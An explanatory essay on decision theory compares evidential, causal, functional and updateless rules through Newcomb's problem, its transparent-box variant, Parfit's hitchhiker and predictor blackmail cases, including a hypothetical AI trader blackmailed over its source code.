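# Blackmail, Information Avoidance and Money Pumps Against Decision Theories That Update on Observations

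## Predictors, observations and rules for choosing

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its options, given what it believes and wants. In most versions, the agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The versions differ in which probabilities they use. This difference rarely affects everyday choices, but it can matter when somebody predicts what the agent will do and arranges the situation according to that prediction.

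Such a person is a predictor. Predictors cause problems for an updating agent, meaning one that treats what it has observed as settled before comparing its options. Philosophers have described predictors who blackmail such agents, charge them to withhold news, and lead them through a series of choices that ends in a guaranteed loss. The theories these cases target developed around an older puzzle about two boxes.

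### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented Newcomb's problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print, in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). The version described here comes from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor who has been right about 99% of such choices puts the $1,000,000 in box B if she expects the agent to one-box, and leaves it empty if she expects the agent to two-box.

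| | She forecast one box | She forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) lists the conditions that make Newcomb's problem a real puzzle: the predictor cannot see the future, she fixes the contents of the boxes before the agent starts deliberating, and she is equally reliable for people who take one box and people who take two. Without the last condition, a predictor with no skill could be right 99% of the time by always forecasting "two boxes" in a population where 99% of people take two. Reliability here means the share of forecasts that are correct over the long run. This is separate from whether the forecast in a particular case is correct, which the agent in the standard puzzle doesn't learn until after choosing.

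One line of reasoning treats the choice as evidence. If the agent takes only box B, the box is 99% likely to be full. If it takes both, the box is 1% likely to be full. Treating dollars as a measure of utility:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

(Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure when they work through the evidential calculation. That is a slip, since their own probabilities give $990,000.)

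The rival argument starts from the fact that the money is already in box B or already absent. Write *p* for the probability that box B is full. Taking only box B is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Taking both boxes is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever *p* is. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* adds a friend who helped the predictor pack the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice would pay better. She will signal "both" whether box B is full or empty, so the agent knows her advice before receiving it, and it seems odd to go against the advice of someone who knows all the facts.

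One-boxers end up rich, but two-boxers answer that they themselves never had the chance to. Schwarz compares this to a choice between two buttons labelled "dark" and "blonde". Anyone who presses the button matching their hair colour gets a thousand if their hair is dark and a million if it is blonde. Nearly everybody who presses "blonde" leaves a millionaire, but this doesn't tell a dark-haired person which button to press. The two sides dispute whether the analogy holds, because the predictor, unlike hair colour, responds to what people choose.

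The puzzle does not need a near-infallible predictor. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher evidential value once her reliability exceeds 50.05%. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, point out that a predictor barely better than chance is sufficient when the stakes are high enough, and they suggest employers judging trustworthiness and spouses judging fidelity as ordinary examples. They also cite a 2009 survey of philosophers with 931 respondents, of whom 31.4% favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one. Neal defends two-boxing for every predictor that anyone could build today, but concedes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus.

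### Conditioning and intervention

The two arguments rest on different operations on probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives an everyday example. Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency that she cannot detect. The deficiency tends to make her grab a banana on the way to work, which she enjoys, and it also tends to give her a migraine, though bananas do not cause migraines.

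Out of 100 days, Cheryl has the deficiency on 20 and eats a banana on 18 of those. She also eats a banana on 8 of the other 80 days. Whether or not she eats one, she gets a migraine on 90% of the days with the deficiency and 10% of the days without it. A colleague who sees her eating a banana should put the chance of a migraine at about 65%, because she has the deficiency on 18 of the 26 banana days. On a day without a banana, the chance is about 12%. This method is called conditioning. It discards the possibilities that conflict with a learned fact and uses every correlation with that fact to update the other probabilities.

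Suppose someone else decides by coin toss whether Cheryl gets a banana. Eating one is no longer evidence about her potassium level, and her chance of a migraine is 26% either way. This is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and cuts the link to its usual causes, so that only its effects change. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes it as do(·).

If a banana is worth 1 to Cheryl and a migraine is worth −20, conditioning gives roughly −12 for eating and −2.4 for abstaining. Intervention gives −4.2 for eating and −5.2 for abstaining. If Cheryl follows the first calculation, she gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about her potassium.

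Defenders of the first calculation can reply that if Cheryl deliberately chooses whether to eat, her eating no longer tracks her potassium as absent-minded snacking did, and the two sets of figures may well coincide. That reply doesn't work for Newcomb's problem because, by stipulation, the predictor forecasts the deliberate choice itself. Neal requires that nothing the agent notices while deliberating, including its own leanings, should change the odds that the forecast matches the final choice.

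### Three rules

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that conditions on the act. For each available act *a*, compute

E(V | OBS = *x*, ACT = *a*)

and perform the act with the highest result. V is the worth to the agent of whatever happens. E is the expected value, the probability-weighted average. The upright bar reads "given", and *x* stands for what the agent has observed. Aloud: the expected value of the outcome, given that I have observed *x* and given that I do *a*. In effect the agent asks which act would be the best news. The formula has no answer for an act to which the agent gives probability zero, since nobody can condition on an impossibility, so EDT ignores such acts.

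Causal decision theory (CDT) replaces one of the conditions with an intervention:

E(V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)

In words, CDT's formula is the expected value of the outcome, given that I have observed *x*, with my act set to *a* and only its effects changing to match. According to Everitt and colleagues, EDT and CDT differ in only one term, the probability of a hidden fact *s* that the act cannot influence, such as the contents of box B. EDT uses P(*s* | *a*), the probability of *s* given the act, and CDT uses P(*s*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts auspicious acts, which are signs of good things, with efficacious acts, which bring them about.

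The do(·) notation is convenient, but CDT can also be stated without it. In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz points out that "intervention" is a technical term, and that an agent whose character fully fixes its choice cannot intervene in that sense but still has a decision to make. He prefers the older formulations by the philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, which list the possible states of everything outside the agent's influence, value the act in each state, and weight that value by the state's present probability. In Newcomb's problem the two states are "box B is full" and "box B is empty", and the result is the calculation with *p* above.

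Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third rule, functional decision theory (FDT):

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*))

P is the agent's set of probabilities, G is a map of what depends on what, and FDT(P, G, *x*) is the answer that the agent's decision procedure returns when given P, G and *x*. The agent evaluates an act *a* by the expected value of the outcome when the output of this procedure on these inputs is set to *a*. Setting the output changes the act and everything else that depends on that output. They compare this to two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither causes the other's display, but anyone who imagines one of them correctly returning a different sum should not imagine the other still showing 7336. A good predictor has in effect already worked through the agent's procedure, so when an FDT agent imagines taking both boxes, it also imagines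 that the predictor forecast this. It therefore expects $11,000 from taking both boxes and $990,000 from taking one, and takes one.

FDT sometimes differs from EDT. In a smoking case built like Cheryl's, a lesion causes both the urge to smoke and cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an FDT agent smokes, because a lesion does not model anyone's reasoning. By the same logic, FDT would have Cheryl eat the banana.

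FDT's main weakness is its graph, G. Pearl explained how to discover causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has explained how to discover the arrows that run from a mathematical function to the places where something computes it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. FDT also requires reasoning about a logical impossibility, because it considers what would follow if a fixed procedure returned something other than what it does return.

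The formulas for EDT and CDT put the observation *x* after the conditioning bar, as a fact the agent has accepted. The FDT formula uses *x* only as an input to the procedure. An FDT agent asks what its procedure should return when given *x*, without first discarding the possibilities in which *x* never happens.

### Acts and policies

There is a more direct way to avoid updating, which is to settle on a policy. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Take someone deciding about an umbrella. The sky is dark on 40% of mornings, and rain follows on 80% of dark mornings and 10% of clear ones. Carrying the umbrella costs 1, and getting soaked costs 5. Two observations and two actions make four policies:

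| If the sky is dark | If the sky is clear | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take it | Take it | −1.0 |
| Take it | Leave it | −0.7 |
| Leave it | Take it | −2.2 |
| Leave it | Leave it | −1.9 |

Someone who plans the night before will pick the second row. Someone who waits, looks out and then decides will do the same thing: under a dark sky taking the umbrella costs 1 and leaving it costs 4 on average, while under a clear sky taking it costs 1 and leaving it costs 0.5. The agreement is no accident. The value of a policy *f* is a sum over observations,

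Σ P(*x*) × E(V | *x*, *f*(*x*)),

and as long as the plan has no bearing on how likely each observation is, or on what lies behind it, the agent can maximise the sum one term at a time. That is what deciding after looking amounts to.

If a predictor decides what the agent will see by forecasting how it would react, then P(*x*) depends on *f*, and the action that looks best under each observation need not belong to the best policy. The standard example is the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take it to the city if she believes its promise to pay her $1,000 on arrival, and she can tell true promises from false ones 99% of the time. Death is as bad as losing $1,000,000. An agent whose policy is to pay gets the ride 99% of the time and loses $10,990 on average. An agent whose policy is to refuse is left behind 99% of the time and loses $990,000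 on average. Once the agent is in the city, however, paying costs $1,000 and gains nothing. EDT and CDT agents both keep the money at that point, so a driver who foresees this leaves them in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares regard a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes as the same case with different details.

Policy choice means picking the policy that is best by the probabilities the agent held before observing anything, and then following it. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it as an algorithm that computes the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs before any input arrives, selects the best mapping, and then answers each input with the output that mapping assigns. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the family of theories that decide this way, and the Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory* credits the idea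 to Wei Dai. Yudkowsky and Soares note that their preferred version of FDT also ranges over policies, although their formula ranges over acts. Everitt and colleagues define a form of EDT that treats the agent's whole future policy as evidence, but this is not enough to make it policy choice, because it still conditions on the history so far. In the city, it too would keep the $1,000. Many philosophers find it hard to accept that policy choice has the agent pay for a ride it has already had.

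If other people can predict how an agent will react to each observation, they have a reason to choose what it observes. A blackmailer can choose to threaten only those he expects to pay. Someone with news can charge an agent for withholding it if the agent foresees that it would choose worse once it knew. A trader can run a money pump, which is a series of offers that are each acceptable when made but together leave the agent with a sure loss. A sure loss means that, however the world turns out, the agent does worse than it would have done under another plan it could have followed. A Dutch book is a money pump built from bets. Whether any of this counts against the agent's decision theory is a further question. Causal decision theorists say that the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality and that the agent who ends up poorer chose correctly. That reply is harder to defend for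 an agent that pays to stay ignorant, or one that accepts every step towards a loss it could have foreseen.

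## When an observation implies that the predictor erred

In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees their contents before choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares take the case from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). Box A holds $1,000, as before. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she forecast that the agent would take box B alone *on seeing it full*. Her forecasts are correct 99% of the time. The agent sees that box B is full.

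The italicised condition is there because some agents would take both boxes if box B were full and only box B if it were empty. A plain forecast of how many boxes such an agent takes would be false whatever the predictor did. A forecast of how the agent would respond to one particular observation can be true, although philosophers still dispute whether puzzles of this kind are well posed.

Once the agent has seen the money in box B, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking box B alone is worth $1,000,000, whether the agent conditions on its act or intervenes on it. So EDT and CDT agents both take the two boxes. In the ordinary problem, an EDT agent takes one box because doing so is evidence that the closed box contains the million, but here the agent already knows what the box contains.

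If the agent takes both boxes, the predictor was wrong, because she filled box B on the forecast that this agent would leave the $1,000 behind. In *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, the EDT agent concludes "Omega made its first mistake!" rather than that its eyes are deceiving it. Omega is a common name for the predictor.

Agents that reason this way rarely see a full box. To calculate their average payoff, let *q* be the probability that such an agent takes both boxes when it sees that box B is empty. Taking both boxes then earns it $1,000.

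| Response to a full box | Forecast correct (99%) | Forecast wrong (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | Box is full: $1,000,000 | Box is empty: $1,000*q* | $990,000 + $10*q* |
| Take both | Box is empty: $1,000*q* | Box is full: $1,001,000 | $10,010 + $990*q* |

An FDT agent makes this comparison even while it is looking at the million. (Yudkowsky and Soares print the $10,010 as "$110,00".) The right value of *q* is 1, because the forecast concerns only the response to a full box, and an agent facing an empty one loses nothing by taking the $1,000. The averages are then $990,010 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so the FDT agent takes one box, as it would for any value of *q*. With *q* at 1, one-boxing has the higher average as long as the predictor is right slightly more than 50.025% of the time.

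When the FDT agent imagines taking both boxes, it considers a strange scenario in which box B is probably empty, even though it can see that the box is full. It imagines this because the predictor has already worked through the procedure the agent is now running.

A two-boxer will find this absurd, and he has a better case in the transparent version than in the ordinary one. The agent doesn't need a well-informed friend to signal which choice pays more, because it can see that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Critics of FDT have a harsher example, in which the agent can see a bomb in the box that FDT recommends taking.

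However, when both boxes are transparent, the one-boxers' argument that they end up rich counts against EDT as well, and an EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing inside them. When Schwarz taught the ordinary Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers turned out to be evidential decision theorists. Many of them agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also favoured taking one box in the transparent version.

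### One failure in a good record

For an agent that takes both boxes, a full box is much stronger evidence that the predictor was wrong about that agent than that she is a poor predictor.

Suppose the agent is unsure of the predictor's reliability, *r*, and represents its belief about *r* with a Beta distribution. A Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution has a density proportional to *r*^(*a*−1) × (1 − *r*)^(*b*−1) and a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*), so a Beta(99, 1) belief has a mean of 99%. When the agent observes one failed forecast, it multiplies the density by the probability of failure, 1 − *r*. The result is Beta(99, 2), with a mean of 99/101, or about 98%.

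The probability that this forecast was correct has fallen from 99% to zero, while the estimate of the predictor's reliability has fallen by one percentage point. If the agent expects to play again tomorrow, a policy of one-boxing is still worth about $980,000 and a policy of taking both boxes about $21,000. Starting from Beta(99, 1), the estimate would drop below the break-even point only after 98 failures in a row.

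One failure lowers the estimate more when the record is shorter. In Arbital's version, the predictor has been right in a couple of dozen games. An agent that began with no opinion (every value of *r* equally likely) and then saw 24 successes would put the predictor's reliability at 25/26, about 96%, and one failure would lower this to 25/27, about 93%. That is still far above the minimum needed for one-boxing.

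Only a full box tests a forecast, so such a record leaves out everyone who finds box B empty. They may say that they would have left the $1,000 behind if it had been full, and nobody can check. Arbital's entry suggests that most of them are wrong about themselves, given how well the predictor does in the cases that can be checked. But suppose the predictor rarely fills the box for anyone. Out of 500 one-boxers and 500 two-boxers, she fills it for 99 of the first group and one of the second. Her visible record is 99 out of 100, yet she has left 401 willing one-boxers with an empty box. One-boxers still get more on average, $198,802 against $3,000, but their advantage is much smaller. Neal's condition that the predictor be equally reliable for both kinds of agent rules this out, and the 99% in the table depends on that condition.

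### Believing it and acting on it

FDT lets the agent accept that the predictor can fail. About one FDT agent in a hundred finds box B empty. That agent knows it would have taken only box B had it been full, so it concludes that the predictor misjudged it and takes the $1,000.

An FDT agent looking at a full box can also agree with the EDT agent that "if I do in fact take both, she was wrong", but it doesn't use that conditional to evaluate taking both. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish an agent's beliefs from the hypothetical scenarios it builds to compare acts. They write that hypotheticals "are not themselves beliefs" and liken them to notes on scratch paper. The agent believes the box is full, but it evaluates taking both using a scenario in which the box probably isn't full. Likewise, an FDT agent that receives a threat meant only for people who pay may be certain that the blackmailer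 has misjudged it, and still refuse.

CDT agents also calculate with scenarios they don't believe. In the ordinary Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor, a CDT agent that leaves with $1,000 will say it would have left with nothing had it taken only box B. In that scenario, a predictor the agent knows to be perfect has made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as the flaw in CDT. A causal decision theorist can reply that the scenario only isolates what the act itself brings about, and that nobody has to believe it. That seems fair, but an FDT agent can say the same about its imagined empty box. The two sides still disagree about which unbelieved scenario should guide the choice.

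EDT agents calculate with their actual beliefs, conditioned on the act. This is tidier, but it causes trouble when the predictor is perfect.

### A predictor who cannot err

A conditional expectation divides by the probability of the condition. Let *t* be the agent's prior probability that it would take both boxes on seeing box B full, and *e* the predictor's error rate. The probability that box B is full and the agent takes both is then *t* × *e*. As long as *e* is above zero, however small, EDT's value for taking both is exactly $1,001,000. When *e* is zero, the calculation divides zero by zero, so the value is undefined.

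EDT ignores acts of probability zero. If the predictor were perfect, an EDT agent who saw that box B was full would have only one act to consider, and would take box B alone. If the predictor erred once in a billion games, the agent would take both boxes. Arbital's entry avoids the problem by stipulating that the predictor might be wrong next time.

The jump disappears if the agent allows some small chance, *h*, that an empty box will look full to it. If it supposes that it takes both boxes, then either the predictor erred or the agent is misperceiving the box. The extra $1,000 is worth taking only if the agent is at least 99.9% sure that the million is real, which requires *h* to be less than roughly a thousandth of *e*. With a 99% predictor, that means fewer than about one illusion in 100,000 looks, which a sober person in good light might achieve. With a predictor who errs once in a billion,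 it means fewer than about one in a trillion, which nobody achieves, so the EDT agent takes one box. EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes in the transparent problem only if the predictor is much less reliable than the agent's eyesight.

CDT's formula conditions on seeing the full box but not on the act, so it can still be defined when the predictor is perfect, provided the full box had some chance of appearing. An agent certain from the start that it would take both boxes should have given seeing a full box probability zero, which leaves CDT's formula undefined too. FDT never conditions on the full box. With a perfect predictor, it compares $1,000,000 with $1,000*q*.

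### What gives way

The following comparison of the three theories draws on these cases together and does not come from any one author. When an agent imagines doing something the predictor did not forecast, it must also imagine a change in what it observed, in whether the forecast was correct, or in some hidden fact such as the contents of a closed box.

A CDT agent drops the assumption that the forecast was correct, while an FDT agent does not hold the observation fixed. An EDT agent holds the observation fixed and drops whichever of the other two assumptions the case does not settle.

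| | Box B closed | Box B open and full |
|---|---|---|
| CDT agent imagines | a wrong forecast | a wrong forecast |
| EDT agent imagines | different contents | a wrong forecast |
| FDT agent imagines | different contents | seeing an empty box |

When box B is closed, an FDT agent has made no observation that could differ between its options, so it varies the contents of the box when it compares them, as an EDT agent does. Since the predictor is only 99% reliable, this means varying the odds of what the box contains. The same applies to an EDT agent that sees into an open box but doubts its eyesight, because the real contents are again unknown to it.

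An EDT agent can also give up a hidden fact after making an observation. Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* describes two Christmas presents, one for you and one for your sister. One holds a toy and the other a lump of coal, and you don't know which is which. You have a decorative sticker to put on one of them. An oracle who generally sees the future accurately tells you that the present you will put the sticker on contains the toy.

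An EDT agent that wants the toy puts the sticker on its own present. It holds fixed what the oracle told it and the assumption that she was right, and lets the contents of the presents vary with the sticker. Gallow, who defends CDT, thinks this is a mistake, since Santa has already packed the presents. If the toy is worth $100 to your sister, she must pay $90 to put the sticker on her own present, and you can see inside both presents, then you would see her waste $90 whichever one holds the toy. An evidentialist could answer that your sister can't see inside and has to go by her evidence. But someone who knows how she reasons could charge her for a sticker, and a blackmailer can exploit much the same reasoning with a letter.

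### Known facts and fixed facts

Gallow's larger subject is how to choose when you already know something about the result. Suppose you can have either $1 or $100, and an oracle tells you that you will take the $1. Gallow advises taking the $100. If you did, either the oracle would not have made her prophecy or it would have been false. If you are reaching for the $100, you should conclude that she was wrong or that you misremember what she said. Knowledge of what you will do can therefore depend on your doing it, and you shouldn't always treat it as settled while you deliberate.

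In a second case, smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and you are confident that nothing else blackens them. The oracle reports that your lungs will blacken. The philosopher Reuben Stern recommends smoking in a similar case because, he argues, you know your lungs will blacken whatever you do. Gallow objects that if you go on to smoke, you knew your lungs would blacken, but not that they would blacken whatever you did.

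Gallow's argument doesn't extend to the transparent boxes, although an FDT agent could describe them in nearly the same terms, saying that box B is full but that this depends on what its procedure returns. Gallow reserves the word "foreknowledge" for knowledge that the future event itself causes. The oracle tells you about your choice because of your choice, so your choice lies in the causal past of what you hear, and you cannot hold all of that past fixed while you imagine choosing differently. Newcomb's predictor works from what the agent was like beforehand. The agent's choice doesn't affect the forecast, so a causal decision theorist can consistently hold both the forecast and the full box fixed. Gallow's cases show that an agent considering a different act may not need to hold an observation fixed if the act causes it. They don't establish the further claim FDT needs, that the same is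 true if a predictor worked through the agent's procedure.

### Why looking changes EDT's answer

EDT takes one box when box B is closed and both when it is open, although the predictor works the same way in both cases. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, explain the switch with a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from causes to effects. The agent's decision and the predictor's forecast each have an arrow to the payoff. Another node represents the agent's policy, here called its decision rule. An arrow runs from this rule to the decision, and a path runs from it through the predictor's method to the forecast.

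In the ordinary problem, an EDT agent that conditions on its decision gets evidence about its rule, and therefore about the forecast and the money. This inference goes backwards along the arrow from rule to decision, then forwards from rule to forecast to money. A CDT agent's intervention blocks this inference by cutting the arrow from rule to decision.

When the boxes are transparent, the agent sees what the predictor did, so the graph gains an arrow from the forecast to the decision. An EDT agent conditions on what it sees, which fixes the forecast and blocks the route through it. Only the direct link from decision to payoff remains, and that link favours taking both boxes. An FDT agent intervenes on the rule and doesn't condition on the forecast, so both routes stay open.

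MacDermott and colleagues then separate two questions that the usual names for decision theories combine. The first is whether a theory conditions, intervenes on physical causes, or intervenes on what they call logical causes. The second is whether it updates on the observation.

| Theory | Boxes as usual | Both transparent |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | two boxes |
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes |
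| FDT with updating | one box | two boxes |
| EDT without updating | one box | one box |
| CDT without updating | one box | one box |
| FDT | one box | one box |

In the last column, whether a theory takes one box or two depends only on whether it updates. Even a version of CDT takes one box if it chooses a decision rule by its prior probabilities, because intervening on the rule has ordinary causal effects on the predictor. Leaving the $1,000 behind therefore doesn't require FDT's unusual view of dependence, with its logical causes. Choosing a rule is not enough, though, if the agent still conditions on the full box.

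Arbital's entry contradicts the third row. According to the entry, timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, takes one box in the transparent problem even when it updates. The conflict seems to come from whether the agent supposes what its procedure returns before or after it conditions on the full box. If it first supposes that the procedure returns "both" and then conditions, the predictor must have erred, and taking both is worth $1,001,000. If it conditions first, the box can become empty again when it supposes "both". With this second order, an agent that starts from even odds about its own response gets the FDT figures, $990,010 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

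Gallow proves in an appendix that the order makes no difference when the evidence concerns nothing downstream of the act. In FDT's model, a full box is downstream of the procedure's output, so the order matters here. Updating first also makes the choice depend on what the agent already expects to do. An agent convinced that it will take both boxes treats the full box as proof that the predictor erred, assumes that error in every scenario it imagines, and so takes both.

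### The driver in the desert

Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure. The driver is the predictor, and reaching the city corresponds to seeing the box full. Paying the driver $1,000 corresponds to leaving $1,000 in box A. An agent that is in the city and intends to keep its money must suppose that the driver mispredicted what it would do.

The payoffs also match, up to a constant. Adding $1,001,000 to each of the hitchhiker's outcomes (losing nothing, $1,000 or the equivalent of $1,000,000) gives $1,001,000, $1,000,000 and $1,000, which are the transparent problem's payoffs for an agent that takes both boxes whenever box B is empty. The average losses of $10,990 for payers and $990,000 for refusers become average payoffs of $990,010 and $11,000. Adding a constant to every outcome never changes which option has the higher expected utility, so a theory whose verdicts depend only on these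 payoffs and on who forecasts what must treat the two cases alike.

The hitchhiker problem also has a less exotic predictor. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* casts the psychologist Paul Ekman, who spent his career studying facial expressions, as a selfish driver with an ordinary reason to care whether he gets paid. What the agent would do in the city determines both whether it pays and what it knows about itself in the desert, which it cannot keep from showing on its face. Because a life is at stake, the problem matters even if the driver reads faces only fairly well.

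Many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is because the money is vivid in the box problem and death is vivid in the hitchhiker problem, or because cheating someone who saved your life feels like a betrayal. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust. But a promise to a rescuer is a reason to pay that has nothing to do with prediction, and people who pay for that reason can consistently take both boxes. The hitchhiker case therefore supports FDT only for people who would still pay after setting aside honesty and gratitude.

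The original story, in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is milder. The narrator's car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and he offers a stranger a large reward for a lift home, payable on arrival. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. The stranger sees that he won't pay, and the narrator spends the night in the desert. Parfit argues that the narrator can't get home by deciding to keep the promise, because he can't decide to do something he knows he will not do. If he could decide it, he would already be a different sort of person.

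Parfit held that, on the theory that each person should do what is best for himself, the traveller should make himself trustworthy if he can, but paying later may still be irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares argue instead that if it is rational to bind yourself in advance to an act, it is rational to act as though you had done so.

In Parfit's counterexample to that kind of inference, an armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, and he begs the robber to go ahead. The robber can no longer influence him and has to flee. The man was rational to take the drug, even though it made him act irrationally. A defender of FDT can object that the drug destroys the man's ability to choose, whereas the hitchhiker in the city is lucid and has only to hand over $1,000. But because the hitchhiker is lucid, he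 can also see that he would now lose nothing by keeping the money.

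## Threats sent only to those predicted to pay

The driver in the desert rescues people she expects to pay her. A blackmailer can choose her victims by making the same kind of prediction, and then an agent does better if nobody expects it to pay. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer holds information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that automatically sends the agent a letter, then publishes the information unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she cannot stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent would pay on receiving the letter. Suppose for now that her predictions are never wrong.

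The letter arrives. A CDT agent takes it as settled that the program is running and compares two figures:

- E(V | do(ACT = pay), OBS = letter) = −$1,000
- E(V | do(ACT = refuse), OBS = letter) = −$1,000,000

It pays. The letter has also told an EDT agent about the program, so refusing can't be evidence that the program isn't running. It pays too. (With a perfect predictor, refusing after a letter has probability zero, so EDT ignores it, just as it ignored taking both transparent boxes. Here the agent pays either way.)

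The blackmailer can work this out beforehand, so she starts the program. She never contacts an agent that would have refused, and that agent keeps its $1,000.

EDT and CDT agents can also work out that they would benefit from being bound to refuse. Suppose that before the blackmailer makes her prediction, someone offers them a contract that irrevocably binds them to refuse. A CDT agent would sign because signing would cause the blackmailer to leave them alone, and an EDT agent would sign because it would be good news. Either would pay up to $1,000 to do so. Once the letter had arrived, however, an agent who had signed would be willing to pay up to $999,000 to get out of the contract.

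In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz accepts that an agent who knows such a problem is coming should bind itself in advance if it can. He denies that the later act is then a rational choice, because on his view a bound agent makes no decision when the moment arrives and just carries out its plan. An FDT agent needs no contract to bind it. With the letter in hand, it compares a scenario in which its procedure returns "pay", so that the letter comes and it loses $1,000, with one in which its procedure returns "refuse" and no letter comes, and so it refuses.

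### How often the blackmailer can be wrong

Let *e* be the probability that the blackmailer wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that she always threatens people who would pay, so the average results of the two policies are:

- Pay: −$1,000
- Refuse: −*e* × $1,000,000

The two policies lose the same amount on average when *e* is 0.1%. Below that, refusing is better. At 0.09% a refuser loses $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses, even when the letter was sent by mistake and it is about to lose a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares then write that the agent would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%. That can't be right, since a refuser would lose only $110 on average. A chance of 0.11% would fit their argument, since a refuser would then lose $1,100 on average.

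The 0.1% threshold requires a very accurate predictor. FDT agents leave $1,000 behind in the transparent box problem when the predictor is right 99% of the time, but they would pay a blackmailer who is equally accurate. She would threaten one refuser in 100, for an average loss of $10,000, and 99 payers in 100, who would each pay $1,000, for an average loss of $990. The cases differ because leaving the $1,000 in box A makes the agent likely to get a million dollars, while refusing the blackmailer saves at most $1,000 and puts a million at risk.

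More generally, if the demand is *D* and the damage is *H*, refusing is the better policy when *e* is less than *D*/*H*. This threshold rises as the demand grows relative to the damage. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an earlier version of the problem, called counterfactual blackmail, in which the demand is a much larger fraction of the damage. An AI system has grown rich on the stock market, and a researcher has obtained its source code. He has built a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million, and he demands $100 million to deactivate it. He is very risk-averse and deploys the virus only if he is confident that the system will pay.

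A CDT agent that learns of the virus prefers losing $100 million to losing $150 million, so it pays. Refusing is the better policy unless the researcher would wrongly threaten more than two-thirds of refusers. A researcher needs hardly any skill at prediction to stay below that rate, and one who can read the victim's program may predict very well.

An EDT agent has an odd way to avoid paying an extremely accurate blackmailer, much as doubts about its own eyesight could lead it to take only one transparent box. It refuses the $1,000 demand if convincing fake letters, with no program behind them, are more than roughly a thousand times as common as the blackmailer's errors. A CDT agent in the same position will believe the letter and pay if it already expects to pay, and will dismiss the letter as a fake if it expects to refuse.

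### Code the blackmailer has already read

If a CDT agent can rewrite its own program and knows that someone is about to steal its source code and use it for blackmail, it will first rewrite itself so that it will refuse. Soares and Fallenstein devised retro blackmail to show where this kind of self-modification fails.

The virus and the demand are the same as before, but now the researcher has the agent's original program. After he gets it, and before he decides whether to deploy the virus, the agent can install a patch that would make it refuse the demand. The agent knows the whole situation. The researcher knows that the agent will have this chance, and he uses the original program, in effect a copy of the agent, to predict whether it will install the patch.

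A CDT agent reasons that its own decision about the patch has no effect on the copy's decision. That leaves four combinations:

| | Copy accepts the patch | Copy declines the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts | No virus, no loss | Virus, loses $150 million |
| Agent declines | No virus, no loss | Virus, loses $100 million |

If the copy accepts, the patch makes no difference to the agent. If the copy declines, the virus is coming anyway and the patch stops the agent from paying to avoid it, which costs the agent another $50 million. So the agent declines, and because it knows that the copy runs the same program, it can consistently be certain that the copy declines too. In that case it would pay any amount under $50 million to keep the patch from being installed, and Soares and Fallenstein put the figure at $49 million. An agent that paid this would then receive the threat and pay another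 $100 million.

With a perfect predictor, the agent and its copy either both accept or both decline. An FDT agent compares these two outcomes and accepts the patch. An EDT agent would also accept, as long as the virus has not yet appeared, because accepting is evidence that the copy accepts.

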